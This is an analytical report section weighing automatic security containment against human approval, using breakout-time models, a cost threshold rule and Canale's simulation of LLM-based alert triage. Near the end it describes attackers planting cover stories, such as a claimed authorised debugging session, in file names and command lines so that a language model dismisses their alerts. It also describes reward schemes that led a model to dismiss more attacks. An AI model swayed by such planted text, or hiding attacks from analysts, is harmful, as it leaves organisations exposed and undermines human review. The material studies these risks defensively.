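To weigh the delay from approval against the mistakes it prevents, an organisation has to estimate how often the wait changes the outcome of an attack, and how the resulting harm compares with that of a wrongful containment. Published data are too thin to settle either question, so the calculations below use invented but plausible numbers, mainly to find out which ones affect the result.

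### The race to the second machine

Suppose that breakout times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average for 2025. The chance that an intruder still on the first machine will leave it in the next minute then doesn't depend on how long they have been there. The chance that they are still there after T minutes is exp(−T/29), which is also the chance that defenders who need T minutes will contain them before they spread. T starts at the intruder's first access, so it includes the time before the first alert.

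If detection, triage and execution take 16 minutes and approval takes another 15, defenders stop intruders before they spread 34% of the time. This rises to 54% with two-minute approval and 58% with no approval. Removing the 15-minute wait stops another 23 intruders in every 100 from spreading, but cutting the wait to two minutes stops 19 of those 23.

The benefit depends heavily on how long everything else takes:

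| Time for all other steps | No approval | Two-minute approval | 15-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 93% | 87% | 56% |
| 16 minutes | 58% | 54% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 13% | 12% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An organisation whose whole response takes 16 hours gains nothing by removing 15 minutes of approval. The value of a percentage saving also depends on the original response time. ReliaQuest's *How You Can Allow AI to Autonomously Stop Threats in Minutes* (2026), a set of sales slides, advertises a reduction of about 80% in mean time to contain. Cutting 31 minutes by 80% would raise the chance of winning from 34% to 81%. Cutting 16 hours by 80% would leave more than three hours, and the defenders would still lose almost every race. Some attacks are too fast for any of the response times in the table. In the exercise that Cadet and colleagues analysed, the core of the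 attack took 60 seconds.

The exponential assumption agrees with the one published figure that can test it. An exponential distribution with CrowdStrike's 2022 average of 84 minutes correctly predicts that 30% of intruders break out in under 30 minutes. But this is a single point on the curve, and other distributions with the same 29-minute mean give very different results when the other steps take 16 minutes:

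| Breakout times | No approval | Two-minute approval | 15-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 58% | 54% | 34% |
| Every intruder takes 29 minutes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Nine in ten take 10 minutes, the rest take 200 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lognormal (many fast intruders, a few very slow ones), with a median of about nine minutes | 36% | 33% | 21% |

Removing a 15-minute wait could stop every intrusion from spreading or none of them, depending on the distribution of times intruders take to spread. The mean time is also uncertain, because published averages may leave out intruders whom defenders stopped early. If the true mean were an hour, defenders would stop 77% of intrusions before they spread if no approval were needed, and 60% with a 15-minute wait.

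An average approval time can mislead here too. The organisation in the earlier example answers 80% of requests in two minutes and the rest, at night, in 90. Judged by its 20-minute average, it would win 29% of races. It actually wins 44% if attacks are spread like its requests, but only 3% if intruders always come at night.

Intruders take longer to attack the directory server, with a median of 3.4 hours to the first attempt in Sophos' cases. If those times are also exponentially distributed, defenders who need 16 minutes act before the attempt in 95% of cases, and those who need 31 minutes do so in 90%. A 15-minute approval therefore lowers the defenders' chance of acting first by five percentage points, compared with 23 points when they are trying to stop the intruder from reaching a second machine.

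The idea of comparing these times is older than breakout statistics. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) studies time-based security, which compares how long a defence holds with how long the defenders take to react. It also found that many records in VERIS, a common format for recording incidents, gave a containment time shorter than the time to discovery. That should never happen, because VERIS measures containment time from the first compromise. The people who filled in the records had probably entered the time they spent on recovery instead. An organisation that took T from such records would overestimate its chances.

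### When acting first costs less

Winning more races is worth paying for only up to a point. The following rule compares the cost of containing a machine at once with the cost of asking first. It uses six quantities:

- **p** is the probability that an intruder really has compromised the machine.
- **C** is the cost of a wrongful containment.
- **c** is the share of wrongful containments that approvers would prevent.
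- **G** is the expected extra loss from a real attack while the request waits.
- **r** is the share of real attacks that approvers would wrongly reject.
- **L** is the further loss that follows such a rejection.

Leaving out the costs that both choices share, the expected costs are:

| | Compromised machine | Healthy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | C |
| Ask first | G + rL | (1 − c)C |

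Acting at once is cheaper when

(1 − p)C < p(G + rL) + (1 − p)(1 − c)C.

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

(1 − p)cC < p(G + rL).

The left side is the expected cost of the mistakes that approval would prevent, and the right side is the expected harm that approval would do. Solving for p gives the threshold:

**p > cC / (cC + G + rL)**

Suppose an intruder who reaches a second machine costs the company $2 million. In the exponential example, a 15-minute wait lowers the chance of preventing this by 23 percentage points, so G is about $465,000. Suppose also that approvers catch 90% of mistakes and never reject a real attack, so c = 0.9 and r = 0. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, the software should act without approval whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 450 / (450 + 465,000), or about 0.1%. If wrongly isolating a production system costs $1 million, the threshold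 is 66%.

Faster approval raises both thresholds, because a two-minute wait reduces G to about $77,000:

| System | Cost of wrongful containment | Threshold with 15-minute approval | Threshold with two-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | $500 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Department's file server | $20,000 | 4% | 19% |
| Production system | $1 million | 66% | 92% |

If the rest of the response takes 16 hours, G is almost zero and the threshold approaches 100% for every system. Removing approval therefore helps organisations with the slowest response the least, even though they may seem to have the strongest case for it.

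The laptop's threshold of 0.1% shouldn't be taken literally. At that level, the software would isolate about 1,000 laptops for each real intruder. This is still worthwhile in the calculation because C stays at $500, but each isolation would cost more if many happened together. The rule also compares only acting and asking, when it may be more sensible to do neither about a one-in-a-thousand suspicion. The example does show that moderate error rates are tolerable on laptops, provided a cap limits how many the software can isolate at once.

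Ending a session is even less disruptive. Slack has built a system that does this automatically when it detects behaviour that strongly suggests an intruder. By this rule, Slack could probably justify acting on weaker evidence, up to the point where frequent logouts annoyed its customers.

### How far the threshold moves

G is the hardest quantity to estimate. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) models the cost of an attack as a function of response time. Assuming one attack a month, it puts the monthly cost at $480 if containment takes one minute and $12,905 if it takes ten. The extra nine minutes therefore cost about $12,400, a small fraction of the $465,000 above. With G at $12,400, the threshold is 3.5% for the laptop and 99% for the production system. If G is instead based on the race to the directory server, with the same $2 million at stake,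 it is about $94,000 and the production threshold is 91%.

Less accurate approvers lower the threshold. Approvers with the error rates of the analysts in Bono's e-mail experiment would have c = 0.46 and r = 0.12. After a 31-minute response, 34% of attacks are still containable, so rejecting a real one gives up a 34% chance of saving $2 million, which makes L about $690,000. The production threshold then drops from 66% to 46%. More accurate approvers therefore strengthen the case for keeping approval, as faster ones do.

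In *From Reconnaissance to Response*, Hossain and Calboreanu (2026) derive a similar threshold for choosing between containment and doing nothing, with no approver. Their system triggers containment when the probability of an attack, multiplied by the expected loss, exceeds the cost of containment. They take their figures from the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. With a containment cost of $15 million, an expected loss of $92.58 million and a 73.9% chance that an attack succeeds, the threshold is 15 / (0.739 × 92.58), or 21.9%. It falls to 7.3% if containment costs $5 million and rises to 51.1% if it costs $35 million.

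The formula is reasonable, but the 21.9% figure isn't reliable enough to reuse. The $15 million is the ransom Caesars reportedly paid, which is a poor measure of what it costs to isolate part of a network. MGM's losses came largely from its own decision to shut down its servers, so part of what is counted as the cost of failing to contain the attack is a cost of containment. The expected loss also appears to already include the 73.9% chance of success, in which case the formula counts that chance twice.

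### Where the probability comes from

Hossain and Calboreanu also work through how a single alert changes p. They start with a 2% chance that an attack is under way. Their detector raises an alert in 90% of attacks and in 3% of harmless cases. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after an alert is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) = 38%.

The alert is still more likely to be false than true, but its probability of being true exceeds the 21.9% threshold. In the earlier example, that probability would easily justify isolating the laptop but not the production system. A second alert, if independent of the first, would raise the probability to 95% and justify isolating both.

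An organisation can't simply use the software's stated confidence as p. Jérémy Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measured the confidence of two language models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, also scored 0.25, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Canale's fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because their training examples always had that value, so thresholds of 66% and 85% would have had the same effect on them.

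Developers can also unintentionally build a threshold into a model through the rewards they use in training. Barnes gave a model one point for each correct containment and took away half a point for each wrongful one. With those weights, the model gains on average by acting whenever the probability of being right is above one in three, whether the target is a laptop or the payment server. Canale rewarded a model for dismissing harmless alerts and penalised it for dismissing attacks, with smaller rewards for sending alerts to a person. The model gained on average by dismissing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. After each of six training runs from one starting model, it dismissed more attacks of unfamiliar types, between 43% and 86% of them compared with 36% before. Canale considers the incentive a plausible explanation but could not prove it, and making the penalty five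 times larger had mixed results.

### Waiting for more evidence

The cost rule treats p as fixed, but the software usually keeps receiving evidence while it waits. Optimal stopping, a branch of mathematics, studies when to act if waiting brings both information and losses. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies it to a defender who counts severe alerts, milder alerts and login attempts every 30 seconds. After each count, the defender updates the probability of an intrusion and either keeps waiting or takes the next of three actions: revoking users' certificates, blocking suspicious addresses, and blocking all traffic into the network. The defender gains one point for each period of normal service and loses up to ten for each period with an intruder inside.

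Hammar and Stadler prove that if only one action is available, the best policy is to take it as soon as the probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold. If several actions are available in a fixed order, each has its own threshold, which is at least as high as the one before it. Blocking all traffic, which cuts off every customer, therefore requires at least as much certainty as revoking certificates. This second result holds if, roughly speaking, more alerts always indicate a higher probability of intrusion.

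The result suggests a way to combine automation with approval. Software could revoke certificates on moderate evidence and ask a person whether to block the network. The less disruptive action would then slow the intruder while the approver decided, and more evidence would be available by the time they had read the request.

These policies work less well against careful intruders. Hammar and Stadler's more skilled simulated attackers produced alert counts that mostly overlapped with those of normal traffic, so the defender learned little from each new count. Their attackers also followed a fixed script. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) instead lets the attacker choose when to begin and stop at any moment. This is more realistic because an attacker who can guess the threshold has a reason to pause before reaching it. A later overview, *Optimal Security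 Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), reports that the original method outperformed leading alternatives on a replica of a network with 31 servers. This is a stronger test than a purely mathematical simulation, but it involved no real customers who could lose service when the defender was wrong.

Delaying containment is worthwhile only if somebody learns something from the delay. *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (2017) models a defender who can watch an intruder before ejecting them. On a decoy machine, the defender should keep watching until there is nothing left to gain. On a normal machine, the best choice is either to eject the intruder immediately or to wait until they move on. The model has no approver, however, and a 15-minute wait for approval can still be worthwhile if the approver uses it to find out whether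 the activity is legitimate, but not if the request goes unread for 14 of those minutes.

*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) estimates how often a check is worth the delay. It simulates a chemical plant where some sensor readings have stopped changing. Either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or the module that converts the readings has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. The wrong repair leaves the plant drifting towards an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the cause. When the evidence fitted both causes, gathering more evidence first was the best choice in 15.5% of decisions. In a set of harder cases with no backup link, the share rose to 33.1%.

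Knowing the true cause makes such checks look pointless. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani scored each option with the cause already known, the answer to whether to check first changed in 15% of the ambiguous decisions in the ordinary set and 22% in the harder one. Reviews after a cyberattack carry the same risk, because once everybody knows the attack was real, the two minutes an analyst spent phoning an engineer look wasted, even though the call was reasonable at the time. The percentages don't apply to security, because the simulation contains only faults, such as broken network links, which can't forge or suppress the evidence a check relies on as an intruder can.

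A temporary restriction can allow time for a check or an approval. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) analyses when software that is waiting for a person should delay things in this way, using the example of an assistant that postpones a meeting because its user hasn't replied. Delaying helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. If an analyst is at their desk, the answer will come soon anyway, and if everyone is asleep until morning, a 30-minute restriction will expire before anybody looks. Such a restriction suits an on-call analyst who usually answers within half an hour. Repeated extensions are harder to justify, at least on a busy server, just as postponing a meeting for the third time annoys people more than postponing it once.

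### Canale's simulation of 73 attacks

Canale compares human review with automatic containment on the same simulated attacks. The imaginary organisation has 200 employees and systems modelled on public descriptions of Google's. Over a day and a half, it faces 73 attacks and its detection software raises 114 alerts. In one version, a person reviews every alert before any containment. In the other, a language model isolates machines and closes alerts itself, and refers only the uncertain cases to a person.

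| | Human review | Automatic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Alerts a person reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful containments per day | Not reported | 2 of 16 |

Raising the confidence required for isolation from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the wrongful containments only slightly, to 1.3 out of 14 a day.

The automatic policy contained 15 fewer attacks, perhaps because it let the model dismiss alerts rather than because it acted faster. An attack whose alerts have all been closed never reaches a person. In a separate test on the same two days of data, Gemini 4's dismissals left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alerts, and flash-lite's left 17. Canale doesn't specify which model supplied the verdicts for the containment test, but losses of that size could explain most or all of the gap. The other 34 attacks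 never produced an alert that either policy could act on, so better detection could have helped contain more of them than any change to approval.

The difference in speed is also uncertain. Canale drew the human review times from an assumed "working-hours distribution" and did not publish its values, so the 28.7 minutes partly reflects that assumption. The two medians also cover different attacks, because the automatic policy's median includes only the 17 it contained, which may have been the easiest to recognise.

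Combining these results with the race calculation gives a rough estimate of how much the speed helps. Suppose every containment took its policy's median time, counted from first access, and breakout times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 29 minutes. Human review would then contain about 12 of its 32 attacks before breakout and about 20 after, while the automatic policy would contain about 12 or 13 of its 17 before breakout and four or five after. The policies would be almost equal at keeping intruders on the first machine, but human review would contain more attacks after breakout, when containment can still prevent theft or encryption.

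The error rate of two in 16 would probably be much worse in a real organisation. Canale's organisation has about 49 attacks a day, which he acknowledges is far more than a real one would face. If it had one attack a week instead, the 14 correct containments a day would fall to about one every 25 days, but the two wrongful ones a day would continue because harmless activity causes them. Only about 2% of containments would then be correct. Under the cost rule, that is still high enough to justify containing a $500 laptop without waiting 15 minutes for approval, but far too low for a $1 million production system.

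Canale did not test the most obvious compromise, in which software contains activity it classifies as malicious with high confidence and people review everything else, including the alerts it would have dismissed. This would keep the fast containments, and analysts would still see the attacks the model missed. Intruders could also no longer avoid review by getting the model to dismiss their alerts. In another of Canale's experiments, an attacker was allowed repeated attempts to plant cover stories in file names and command lines, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging session. Within eight attempts, flash-lite dismissed 56% of the attacks it had not already dismissed.

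Canale tested tighter limits on dismissing alerts, though not together with automatic containment. The riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close others only when its stated confidence was at least 0.9. Across three simulated periods, Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 attacks that its verdicts could have hidden from analysts, but in three new periods it hid four of 23.

If people reviewed every dismissal, they would have about 60 alerts a day to read instead of six, assuming each automatic containment deals with one alert. The automatic policy saved 70 reviews a day, about 54 by letting the model dismiss alerts and only 16 by letting it contain attacks.
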